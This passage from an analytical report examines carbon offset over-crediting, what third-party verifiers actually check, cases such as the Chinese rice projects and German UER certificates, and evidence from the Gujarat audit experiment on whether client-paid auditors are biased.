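The overlap doesn't make the ratios wrong. Two researchers extracted the numbers independently, the data are public, and the synthesis includes Guizar-Coutiño's forest study, which raised the average. But the team had to judge which comparisons were credible and whether the samples were representative, and several members' own studies were among those being judged. The synthesis is therefore a useful summary of the primary studies, but not an independent check on them.

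The same is true of some of the support for it. In the Öko-Institut's *Climate impact of carbon credits is substantially overestimated*, Schneider says that analyses by the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative confirm that these project types carry high risks. The Öko-Institut, where he works, co-founded that initiative.

### Earlier and later estimates

In an earlier version of the analysis, *Systematic review of the actual emissions reductions of carbon offset projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2023) estimated that 12% of existing credits in the four main sectors of the voluntary market represented real reductions. They applied the result for wind farms to all renewable energy. Their cookstove ratio, 0.4%, came from one study of a project that accounted for about 1% of Verra's cookstove credits. The published version dropped the extrapolation to the whole market and added Gill-Wiehl's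 51 projects, which raised the cookstove ratio to 10.8%. The increase from 12% to 16% therefore doesn't mean that credits improved.

The working paper included a test that the published version left out. The team asked what would happen if credited projects performed as well as similar activities without credits, which had ratios of 17% for cookstoves and 39% for forestry. Almost 80% of the credits would still not have represented real reductions. The team also found that smaller studies tended to report higher ratios, a possible sign that journals and researchers favour positive results. If so, the pooled ratios are too high.

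For credits outside the pool, the best evidence comes from assessments of the Kyoto schemes, which issued most credits. Cames, Harthan and colleagues assessed the CDM for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016). They found that 85% of projects had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were additional and not overestimated, and only 2% had a high likelihood, as quoted in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025). Of the projected credits, 7% had a high likelihood of being additional, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why did the Clean Development Mechanism produce low quality carbon offsets*. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* also cites an analysis concluding that about 75% of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to be additional.

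These percentages measure something different from Probst's, although they look similar. A project with a low likelihood of delivering real reductions may still deliver some, so nobody can convert the 85% into tonnes. Another difference is that Cames and colleagues studied the CDM's later years, when HFC-23 plants no longer dominated it. Still, their result makes it hard to believe that most of the credits nobody has studied closely are sound.

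Romm and colleagues conclude that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their impact by a factor of five to ten or more, which means that 10–20% or less of the claimed reductions are real. They reviewed the literature without pooling its results, and they took their figure for the whole market from Probst. Probst called the review a valuable overview but noted that it doesn't critically appraise the underlying studies, according to e-mc2.gr's *Carbon offsets fail to cut global heating due to ‘intractable’ systemic problems*. Romm and colleagues name a few exceptions that avoid the worst problems, including landfill gas capture, some clean cookstoves and some technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

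Later reviews have added little independent evidence. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) cites both Probst and Romm for the conclusion that the vast majority of offsets don't represent real reductions. A Brookings report (2026) repeats the 16% figure, with the qualifier that it applies to the projects investigated.

The campaign group Corporate Accountability also arrived at 80%, but by a different method. Its report *Built to Fail?* examined 47 of the largest projects of 2024 and classed 80% of the credits that buyers retired from them that year as "problematic", meaning that buyers couldn't rely on them to deliver the promised reductions. The figure is the share of credits that came from doubtful projects, and those projects may have achieved part of what they claimed.

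Verra's *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market* objects that the group relied on scores from rating agencies and judged many projects by methodologies that have since been updated. The second objection also applies to Probst's pool, in which the Chinese wind farms date from 2007 to 2012. Verra and Gold Standard have since stopped accepting new wind projects in most countries. The 16% is therefore a poor guide to credits issued under the newest rules, but buyers were still counting credits from the older methodologies against their emissions in 2024.

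## What verifiers check: conformity with the rules or the truth of the claim

Verifiers had approved the claims behind all these credits. Whether they did their job badly depends on what they were supposed to check. An audit can test conformity, meaning that a claim follows the methodology and agrees with the documents supplied. It can also test whether the claim is true, meaning that the project avoided or removed the tonnes claimed. If the dairy farm uses the permitted 4 tonnes per cow when the best evidence supports 3, its claim conforms but isn't true.

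### What the standards require

Verifiers work to ISO 14064-3, an international standard for checking greenhouse gas claims. ICR's *Validation and verification specifications*, the rules of a smaller registry, require the verifier and its client to agree on the objectives, scope, criteria, level of assurance and materiality before an audit begins. Verra sets all of these in advance except the scope. Under its *VCS Standard* (2025), the objective is to assess conformance to Verra's rules and the methodology, and the criteria are Verra's own rules. The accreditation body IAS (2025) likewise defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled".

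The level of assurance is how confident the verifier must be. For verifications, Verra requires "reasonable" assurance that the claim is free of material errors, omissions and misrepresentations. Accountants use the same phrase for high but not absolute confidence, based on standardised procedures and testable evidence. But ICVCM warns that carbon verification wasn't designed to meet financial audit standards and that the shared wording has caused confusion. Major audit firms remain cautious about giving reasonable assurance over carbon credits.

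Materiality is how large the errors can be before they count against the claim. Verra sets the threshold at 1% of the reported tonnes for large projects and 5% for others, with all errors added together. For the farm, 5% is 400 tonnes. Counting 50 cows too many would add 200 tonnes to the baseline, and the claim could still pass. Using 4 tonnes per cow instead of 3 adds 2,500 tonnes, more than six times the threshold, but the verifier doesn't count this as an error if the methodology allows the figure.

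The verifier reads the project developer's documents and sometimes visits the site. Verra requires a visit at validation, at the first verification and whenever the project reassesses its baseline. At most other verifications, the verifier decides whether to visit based on its own risk assessment, and must give its reasons if it doesn't. If a project has too many small sites to check individually, the verifier can use a statistically sound sample. For example, if it checks 50 of 1,000 village biogas plants and finds that 45 comply, only 900 of the plants can earn credits.

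These rules let the verifier check more than conformity. Verra also requires projects to be "accurate and conservative", and a verifier must object if, for example, a developer uses a published default from the wrong climatic zone. Verra strengthened this principle in December 2025, but had said earlier that it already reviewed projects against its core principles as well as its methodologies. Verifiers who ignore an implausible number therefore can't always say the rules left them no choice.

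### The case for the verifiers

In *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (July 2025), Giles and Coglianese challenged the idea that auditing could restore trust in credits. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), which represents the verifiers, replied that Giles and Coglianese had misunderstood what verifiers do. In its view, a verifier assesses whether a project conforms to the methodology and the registry's rules.

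The association left the rest as "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry, but sources disagree about what the rest covers. REDD-Monitor, in *Caveat emptor*, takes the phrase to refer to the issuing of credits, which is hardly controversial, since registries do issue them. Giles and Coglianese, in a reply reprinted there, take it to refer to the integrity of credits, which would mean that verifiers don't consider themselves responsible for ensuring that credits are real.

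Verra defends the verifiers in similar terms. It wrote that an auditor's job is "not to invent the rules" but to determine whether a project has credibly followed them. Verra expects the rules themselves to deal with uncertainty through conservative criteria, deductions for leakage and reserves against losses.

This division of labour helps ensure that identical projects are treated alike. Suppose a verifier rejects a cookstove claim because it thinks the approved 10% efficiency for open fires is too low. Another verifier might accept the same figure, so two identical projects would earn different numbers of credits, and developers would soon learn to hire the more lenient verifiers. If the default is wrong, the registry can change it for everyone at once. Similarly, ICVCM's expert group wants verifiers to bear some responsibility for severe over-crediting, but only where the methodology's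 calculation methods aren't the cause.

Verifiers have some influence on the rules, because Verra also hires them to assess draft methodologies. Kyle Holland's warning about the forest methodology VM0015 came from such an assessment. The auditor did his job, but the registry kept as an option the text he had warned about.

But the verifiers' defence also depends on the registry checking what they leave out. Verra's *VVB 101* (2024), a training course for verifiers, tells them that they must make the "judgement" call on conformance, and that their reading of a rule prevails if the developer disagrees. Verra's staff don't audit the project again. So the verifier relies on Verra to write sound rules, and Verra relies on the verifier to check the facts of each project. If a project follows the rules but still produces too few real reductions, they may both miss it.

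### What buyers were told

Buyers were told that verification covers more than conformity with the rules. Verra's *VCS Program Details* says that credits represent reductions or removals that are additional, durable and robustly quantified, and that validation, verification and Verra's own review "confirm that each unit reflects these characteristics". Giles and Coglianese quote Verra as claiming that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". They also found that market participants called auditors the "backbone" and "cornerstone" of credit integrity, and that the IAVVB called them "a foundational component of environmental market credibility".

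A verifier who checks only conformity with the rules can confirm that a project is "additional" if the word means that the project passed the methodology's test for additionality. But a company that uses a credit to cancel out a tonne of its own emissions needs a tonne to have actually been avoided or removed, and is unlikely to read the word that way.

ICVCM acknowledges in a report that people sometimes mistake verification for a judgement on a credit's overall quality, and its expert group recommends explaining the verifier's role better. But the same report calls verifiers' assessments "fundamental to the credibility, transparency and integrity of carbon credits", which makes the mistake understandable among buyers.

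### Rules that require judgment

The HFC-23 plants provide the best evidence for the verifiers' defence, because their reports could be fully conformant and still inflated.

Additionality is harder to check, because the rule itself concerns what would have happened without the credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that verifiers approved large wind and hydropower projects in China as additional, although many had state-backed finance and support from renewable energy mandates.

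Project developers often argue for additionality with an investment analysis, which aims to show that a project wouldn't be profitable enough without credits. A hypothetical wind farm costs $100 million to build and runs for 20 years, and its investors want an 8% return. The table shows how the result of the analysis depends on the income they expect.

| Expected yearly income after running costs, without credits | Return | Additional? |
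|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7.8% | Yes |
| $10.5 million | 8.4% | No |

A 5% difference in the income forecast determines whether all of the credits are valid or none are. The verifier can check the arithmetic and compare the forecast with wind measurements and power contracts, but it still has to judge which income is realistic. The materiality threshold doesn't help, because it applies to errors in the reported tonnes, not to the income forecast.

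Giles told Mongabay that she had counted over 100 such judgments in a single audit. Many of them may have had little effect on the number of credits, but the wind farm shows that one can be enough. A verifier who accepts a doubtful forecast can't put all the blame on the methodology, which left the decision to the verifier. (Whether being paid by the client affects these decisions is a separate question.)

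### The Chinese rice projects

The defence that verifiers only check conformity with the rules fails for 37 rice projects in China, where the verifiers missed breaches of those rules. Flooded paddies give off methane, and the projects claimed credits for managing the water differently. Verra had registered all 37 under a CDM methodology and issued 4.56 million credits to 25 of them. Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025) reports that Verra reviewed the projects after a whistleblower raised concerns, and rejected all of them in August 2024.

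Verra found that project developers had overstated the area of their fields, wrongly classified projects as small-scale, and failed to demonstrate additionality. They also lacked evidence for their baselines and for having carried out the projects as described. Satellite and other remote-sensing data supported the findings. Some of these points involve judgment, but a verifier could have checked the claimed area of a field against a satellite image.

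Verra asked the four verifiers involved to explain why they had missed the problems and how they would prevent a recurrence. It considered their answers inadequate and, in March 2025, suspended them from auditing agriculture and forestry projects (Verra, 2025). The suspension of the German firm TÜV Nord Cert covers only projects in China.

The suspensions, which Verra cites as evidence that its oversight works, show that it was willing to punish verifiers, but its own reviews had let the projects through. The methodology was also partly at fault. Verra had withdrawn it in March 2023, and its *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025) mentions concerns about the methodology as well as weak audits. In January 2025, developers still owed compensation for about 4 million credits.

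### German certificates for projects in China

In 2020 Germany began letting oil companies work toward their climate targets for transport fuel by funding projects abroad that cut emissions from oil and gas production. These cuts are known as upstream emission reductions (UER). The projects had to be new and additional. German inspection firms verified them, and the Federal Environment Agency (UBA) approved them.

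In 2024 the broadcaster ZDF reported that more than a quarter of the projects were fake and estimated that the suspect ones were worth over €600 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects serious environmental crime in Chinese CO2 reduction projects*. UBA was examining 40 of the 69 projects it had approved in China. A document from the German Bundestag also refers to reports that some of the projects existed only on paper.

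By that September, the authorities had established much less. UBA had blocked certificates for 215,000 tonnes from eight projects, according to S&P Global's *Germany suspends UER certificates from eight Chinese projects* (2024). The certificates were worth about €18 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024). In one case, UBA used satellite images and technical analysis to show that a project had started earlier than the rules allowed. It also stopped certificates for 159,574 tonnes after threatening to inspect sites in person.

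Berlin prosecutors were meanwhile investigating 17 managers and employees of inspection firms on suspicion of deceiving UBA about whether projects existed, or at least whether they qualified. If the suspicion is correct, neither a stricter methodology nor a closer reading of the verifiers' reports would have helped, and UBA would have needed evidence from somebody else. If project developers had instead deceived the verifiers, a thorough visit to the right site should have shown whether the equipment was there.

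The verifiers' accreditation may not have covered this work. According to an expert statement to the Bundestag, two of the firms were accredited only for a few European countries, and Germany's accreditation body had never included UER projects in its accreditations for greenhouse gas verifiers. The statement reports finding no public information on the firms' accreditations in 2022 and 2023. UBA could not simply send its own inspectors, because China would have had to approve a joint visit, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Investigating fraudulent climate projects in China highest priority*.

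Verra rejected four other projects in China after their verifiers couldn't confirm that the authorities had authorised the projects or that the developer's documents were authentic. A conformity check is only as reliable as the developer's documents, unless the verifier can obtain evidence that the developer doesn't control.

### Which failures a better rule or a better check would have prevented

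| Failure | Better rule | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 plants kept their waste ratio at the cap | Yes: the later 1% cap removed the gain | No: the reports could comply fully |
| Cookstove projects used generous defaults | Yes: a lower default | No: the methodology allowed them |
| C-Quest reported missing stoves as working | No: this already broke the rules | Yes: surprise visits to homes chosen by the verifier |
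| Rice projects overstated their area | No: this already broke the rules | Yes: satellite images |
| UER projects reportedly didn't exist as described | No: the rules already required real, new projects | Yes, but by someone else if the verifiers took part in the fraud |
| Wind farms would have gone ahead without credits | Partly: the registry can exclude the whole type | Partly: a verifier can reject the obvious cases |
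| Forest baselines missed a later change in government policy | Partly: more frequent updates | No: nobody could have verified the forecast in advance |

The breaches investigators have found are small compared with the over-crediting researchers estimate. The credits issued to the rice projects, the excess Verra cancelled at C-Quest and the UER certificates UBA refused add up to less than 10 million tonnes, against the 812 million unreal credits in the pool Probst and colleagues studied. Investigators must have missed other breaches, so the comparison is rough, but they would have to have missed a great many to explain most of the gap. Generous rules and doubtful judgments are a more likely explanation. Probst told Mongabay that fixing the audits would often still leave flawed methodologies.

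Some errors would remain even with better rules and better checks. For example, a forecast of forest loss made in good faith can soon become too high because government policy changes. A registry can guard against this by issuing fewer credits than the forecast implies, but some projects would then receive too few credits for the reductions they made.

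## Does payment by the client bias the verifier?

Client-pays can't explain over-crediting that the rules allowed, because a verifier with a different paymaster would have approved the same claims. It might explain why verifiers accepted doubtful forecasts and missed breaches of the rules. Giles and Coglianese think it does, and their argument rests on four premises:

1. The client can replace the verifier.
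2. The verifier depends on repeat business, from this client or from others who hear how strict it is.
3. The work leaves room for judgment, so the verifier can approve a doubtful claim without openly breaking a rule.
4. Penalties for approving inflated claims are too small or too rare to outweigh the business that a refusal would cost.

A verifier that thinks only of money will then approve a doubtful claim whenever

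profit lost by refusing > chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose refusing a claim would lose the verifier a client worth $100,000 in future profit, and a suspension would cost it $2 million. Approving the claim is more profitable as long as the chance of suspension is below 5%. If verifiers are so scarce that the verifier can quickly replace the client, a refusal might cost only $20,000, and approving is more profitable only if the chance is below 1%.

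The premise about repeat business is plausible for carbon projects, which need a verifier repeatedly. The firm that validates a project can also verify its results later, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025), so one client can supply years of work. Giles told the climate news outlet Drilled that nobody would rehire a firm that told a project developer 80% of the project's credits were undeserved. ICVCM is more cautious and thinks the conflict varies with a verifier's size, business model and pattern of clients. A large inspection company that also tests toys and ships would be hurt less by losing a carbon client than a small specialist would.

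Accreditation rules are meant to protect impartiality, but mostly against conflicts of interest other than payment by the client. When Drilled asked the UN body that supervises the Paris Agreement's new carbon market about clients paying their verifiers, the body referred to its accreditation standards. These don't address payment by the client, though they treat consulting for a project or helping to finance it as threats to a verifier's impartiality. They leave each verifier to analyse the threats to its own impartiality.

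### Shading on purpose and self-serving bias

The inequality describes a verifier that knowingly favours its client. Giles and Coglianese put at least as much weight on self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favour without noticing. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued in 1997 and again in 2002 that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

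On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast, Giles described some of the laboratory evidence. In one experiment, researchers asked auditors to imagine that they represented the seller in an invented transaction. The auditors' conclusions favoured the seller, although nobody was paying them and nothing depended on the result. In another, requiring financial auditors to explain their reasoning to a small board made the bias worse, although the researchers had expected it to make the auditors more careful.

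A carbon verifier has many chances to err in this way. For example, after weeks with a wind farm's staff and spreadsheets, a verifier may honestly find the developer's income forecast convincing, even if all the credits depend on it. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) reports that Giles and Coglianese expect self-serving bias to be especially strong in carbon markets because the evidence is ambiguous.

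The remedy depends on the kind of bias. Inspections and penalties can deter a verifier that deliberately slants its reports, but they have less effect on one that believes its own conclusions. Changing who pays might not be enough either. If auditors favour a client they have only imagined, they may also favour a project developer whose staff they work with every day, even when the registry pays them.

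### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how some auditors were hired and paid, then measured how accurately they reported pollution.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and wastewater pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports useless and hardly read them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors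 were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233, for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
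- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants to compare reported with actual pollution under both systems. They had not warned these plants' auditors that back-checks were possible.

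| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between audits and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

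Where plants chose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% exceeded it. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system.

The new system didn't simply attract more honest firms. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it. (The same-firm estimate for the gap between audits and back-checks points the same way but is less precise, and could be due to chance.)

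Duflo and colleagues also write that auditors in the new system reported readings 50 to 70% higher, and Giles and Coglianese repeat the figure. The percentages seem to describe how much of the under-reporting disappeared, because readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations and auditors had been under-reporting by 0.30. Reported pollution itself rose by a smaller percentage. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the increase was about 27 milligrams per litre, which is nearly as much as the legal limit of 30 but small compared with the average of 191 found in back-checks.

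About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear, because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

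### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together because the sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that client-pays alone caused the false reports, or that ending it alone would stop them. The new system also nearly doubled the fee, and an auditor who earns 24,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000 has a reason to invent readings whoever the client is. Duflo and colleagues doubt that better pay would have helped without monitoring, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money.

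The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This part of the study wasn't randomised, so something else that changed that January could have caused the rise.

The other piece of evidence, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, supports the defenders of client-pays. The researchers eventually back-checked plants that still chose their own auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then began to report more accurately at such plants, even though the plants still hired and paid them. If the result holds, a realistic threat of a second measurement can improve audits even under client-pays.

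They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Deliberate fabrication is probably less common in carbon markets than it was in Gujarat, since Verra at least reviews the reports. But the comparison is close for a count of working stoves or a measurement of a rice field, because a second party can go and check.

Nobody can back-check a forest baseline. The auditors in Gujarat misreported quantities that an instrument could measure, and many of them must have known it, so the experiment is mainly evidence about deliberate misreporting. It provides little evidence about how far an honest verifier leans towards the client when two forecasts both look reasonable. That bias could be smaller than the bias in Gujarat, because the verifier isn't lying, or larger, because nobody can catch it.

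### Ninety-five over-credited projects

Giles and Coglianese looked for signs of the same problem in carbon markets. They identified the auditors of 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects registered with Verra that either Verra or peer-reviewed research had found to be seriously over-credited. The projects had passed 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 verifiers on Verra's approved list at the end of 2024 had carried out at least one of them. Giles and Coglianese concluded that the fault lay in how the market is set up, since so many different firms had approved over-credited projects.

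Verra replied that the two had hand-picked 95 projects they already knew were over-credited, out of 2,485, and that four verifiers did most of the problematic validations. It also blamed other causes, such as the alleged fraud at C-Quest and "a self-acknowledged bad actor" at Kariba, and pointed out that the sources that criticised the forest projects hadn't faulted the verifiers. On clients paying their verifiers, Verra noted that companies also pay for their own financial audits, food safety inspections and environmental certificates, and asked, "Who else would?" In its view, what matters is whether somebody oversees the auditors properly.

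In their answer, reprinted by REDD-Monitor, Giles and Coglianese said they had never claimed the sample was representative. They had wanted to know whether a few careless firms had approved the worst projects or many had. Whether the over-credited projects resulted from fraud, error or optimism didn't matter to them, because verifiers had signed off on all of them. They described Verra's defence of letting clients pay verifiers as "but everyone does it", and noted that Verra hadn't disputed that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. That August, Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported a rebuttal by the verifiers' own association, but according to Giles and Coglianese, even the association acknowledged some "subjective bias" in auditors' work.

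Both sides draw too strong a conclusion from their numbers. Verifiers approved all 95 projects, but a project whose verifier refuses to sign receives no credits, so it can't be over-credited or enter the sample. A study that starts from bad credits will find only approvals, even if verifiers reject half of all claims.

The count of 21 firms is also weak evidence that payment biases verifiers. Suppose payment has no effect, all verifiers are equally careful, and each of the 95 projects gets one verifier at random. A firm with only 1% of the market would still have a 62% chance of auditing at least one project (1 − 0.99⁹⁵). If all 33 firms had equal shares, about 31 of them would appear in the sample. So 21 out of 33 is unsurprising, whoever pays. The count does make it unlikely that one or two rogue firms were behind all the scandals, which is what Giles and Coglianese mainly wanted to show.

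The evidence about Verra's four firms has the same problem. If they validate most forest, rice and cookstove projects, they will have validated most of the bad ones too, even if they are no worse than their competitors. Verra didn't say what share of all such projects they validated. The 95 projects are only those that somebody had already investigated and found deficient, so it isn't very reassuring that they make up under 4% of Verra's registered projects.

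The study has no comparison group of verifiers who reviewed similar projects but worked for someone other than the project developer. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of client payment from the effects of generous rules, hurried work or deception by the developer. For example, a reporter for Drilled saw documents for an Indian project that claimed to have handed out 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs and listed about 20 interviews with the people who used them. The verifier may have wanted to please its client, had too little time, or followed a methodology that required no more interviews.

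Some individual audits suggest bias more strongly. Giles and Coglianese report that one verifier saw unattended fires throughout a forest project's site and still agreed that the project had no fire risk. No methodology requires a verifier to ignore what it has seen, so bias is the most likely explanation, though not a certain one. A single case also can't show how common such bias is.

Finding a comparison group is difficult because nearly every project is audited, and the client is nearly always the audited party. Foster, Wang and colleagues report in *Assessing audit impact and thoroughness of VCS forest carbon offset projects* that over 99% of the forest offset projects that traded in 2016 had passed an audit. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. Verra is therefore right that clients normally pay their auditors, but Duflo and colleagues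 take this as a sign that many other markets share the problem.

At least one registry, Isometric, now chooses and pays the verifiers itself and charges the buyers of credits. Isometric
 handles carbon removal, so its verifiers could serve as a comparison group only for verifiers of similar removal projects elsewhere. Comparing them with the verifiers of Verra's forest projects would mix the effect of who pays with the much greater difficulty of setting a forest baseline.

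Transparency International U.S. concluded in 2025 that the way project developers select auditors puts the auditors' independence at risk, and ICVCM's expert group discussed conflicts of interest at length in 2026. Neither measured whether verifiers with more at stake approve more credits.

### How much sanctions deter

Verra's case depends on the fourth premise being false. If punishment is likely and severe enough, a verifier will resist its client. Verra suspended the verifiers of the Chinese rice projects, and since 2024 it has scored all its verifiers on consistency, accuracy and adherence to its standards, with suspension as the last resort.

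The CDM had earlier gone further when its Executive Board suspended Det Norske Veritas, one of its largest verifiers, in November 2008 and another, SGS, in September 2009, over problems with staff qualifications and internal review. Even the biggest firms therefore had reason to take the threat of suspension seriously. But the Board reinstated both within about three months, and it had punished them for poor procedures, which a firm can fix without becoming stricter with its clients. A drop in inflated claims after the suspensions would be good evidence of deterrence, but nobody seems to have measured one.

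Registries also may not be able to use the threat often. According to a UN report that ICVCM cites, ten firms carried out about 99% of the CDM's verifications in 2023–24. Suspending one of them would delay many projects, so the shortage of verifiers makes it harder for a registry to punish one. ICVCM's experts found that programmes hold verifiers to account unevenly for errors that lead to over-crediting, and that this can weaken the incentive to be careful. They want tougher consequences, but not so tough that firms leave the market. Giles said on the podcast that four auditors had signed off on Kariba and that all four were still auditing.

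Auditors in Gujarat had always risked losing their licence, but this made little difference while nobody checked their readings. They became more accurate in the first year of back-checks, before the researchers had announced any reward or penalty for accuracy. In the inequality, a severe punishment has little effect if the chance of detection is close to zero.

However, detecting violations isn't enough if penalties don't follow. The same researchers also doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. In the preliminary results of their companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

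Verra's reviews make it more likely that errors visible in the documents will be caught. They help much less when the documents are consistent but false, as C-Quest's were, or when the verifier made a generous judgment that it can defend. The scorecards are promising, but they began too recently to have influenced most of the audits that Giles and Coglianese counted.

### Credit ratings with two different payers

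Credit ratings allow a comparison that carbon markets do not, because most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate but some charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

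Because both agencies rated the same companies, the companies' quality can't account for the gap. The agencies might differ in their methods or in what companies tell them privately, but those differences alone wouldn't explain why the gap grows with the business at stake. They might explain it if an agency also learns more about its bigger clients, so the study doesn't prove that payment biases ratings.

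A rating resembles a carbon baseline more than a dust reading does, because ratings and baselines are both judgments about the future. Together, the ratings study and the Gujarat experiment make it likely that payment by the client biases carbon verifiers to some extent. Neither study helps much in estimating how many credits the bias adds.

### An experiment that would settle it

Registries could learn a good deal about this bias from records they already have. If project developers shop for lenient verifiers, they should change firms more often after a strict audit, and the next firm should approve more. To detect this pattern, a registry would also have to record audits that ended in refusal or that the client broke off.

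A proper test would randomise who chooses and pays the verifier, and separately randomise back-checks:

| | No back-checks | Unannounced back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Project developer chooses and pays | Today's system | Tests Verra's view that oversight is enough |
| Registry assigns and pays | Tests the effect of client-pays alone | Closest to the Gujarat package |

The fee would have to be the same in all four groups, or the test could not separate the effect of independence from that of better pay, a problem the Gujarat experiment may have had. The registry should assign verifiers only after project developers have submitted their claims, since a developer that expects a strict verifier may claim less. At the end, a separate team would have to recount stoves or remeasure fields in every group, including those without back-checks, to find out which verifiers had been accurate.

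Such a trial would need hundreds of projects. By a common rule of thumb, each side of a comparison needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² projects. If the share of a claim that verifiers approve has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × 4² = 256 projects on each side, or 512 in all. The same 512 could test the effects of both client payment and back-checks, because each comparison uses the whole sample. Testing whether back-checks work better under one payment system than the other would take about four times as many projects, or 2,048, which is close to the total on Verra's register.

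Forecasts and baselines need a different design, because nobody can remeasure them. Researchers could give the same project file to several dozen verifiers and tell some that they work for the project developer, some for the registry and some for a buyer. The researchers wouldn't need to know the true baseline. Since the files are identical, any systematic difference between the groups in the tonnes approved would have to come from who the verifiers thought they were working for. If all the groups approved the same inflated figure, the more likely cause would be the methodology, or a habit that verifiers share regardless of who hires them.

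## Carbon markets in which no party gains from an accurate number

Having a party other than the project developer choose the verifier helps only if that party wants an accurate number. In much of the carbon market, nobody involved in the sale has a strong reason to want one.

In a carbon market where no party gains from an accurate number, every party is at least as well off with a number that is too high, and the harm from the error falls outside the transaction. Cabiyo and Field (2025) write in *Embracing imperfection* that everyone who handles a credit can often earn more from volume than from accuracy, and that the climate bears the risk because buyers usually have no recourse when credits prove inflated. Battocletti (2024) makes the weaker claim that no relevant player has enough incentive to ensure quality, which allows for a buyer who cares a little about it.

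Suppose the invented forest project, which received 680,000 credits for saving 80,000 tonnes, costs $480,000 a year to run. If it had received only 80,000 credits, it would have to charge $6 each to cover that cost. With 680,000, it needs to charge only 71 cents. A company that wants 80,000 credits to call itself carbon neutral pays $480,000 in the first case and about $56,500 in the second, for the same claim. But in the second case its credits represent only about 9,400 tonnes, and nothing offsets the other 70,600 tonnes it emitted. If the price stays at $6, the developer keeps the whole gain and the buyer is no worse off.

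The extra warming harms people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. A rival developer that counts honestly also loses, because it can't sell at 71 cents, but it has no say in the other project's audit.

Having clients pay their verifiers is a different problem from having no party that gains from an accurate number. A company pays the auditor of its own accounts, but investors lose money if inflated profits lead them to overpay for its shares. They want an accurate audit even if the auditor has a reason to distort it, so giving them more control over the audit should help. Giving a carbon buyer more control over verification helps only if that buyer would lose something from an inflated count.

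### What each party gains from a higher count

Cynthia Giles told Mongabay that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit from more credits: "Everybody has the same interest." How much they benefit varies a lot.

| Party | Gain from a higher count | Possible loss if someone exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Project developer | The sale price of each extra credit | Having to replace the excess credits |
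| Verifier | A satisfied client, though usually no higher fee | Suspension |
| Registry | Roughly 23 to 30 cents per tonne or credit, plus small fees on later transactions | Buyers' trust |
| Broker or exchange | A margin or fee on each credit traded | Unsold credits that lose value |
| Buyer | Cheaper credits for the same claim | Bad publicity or a lawsuit |

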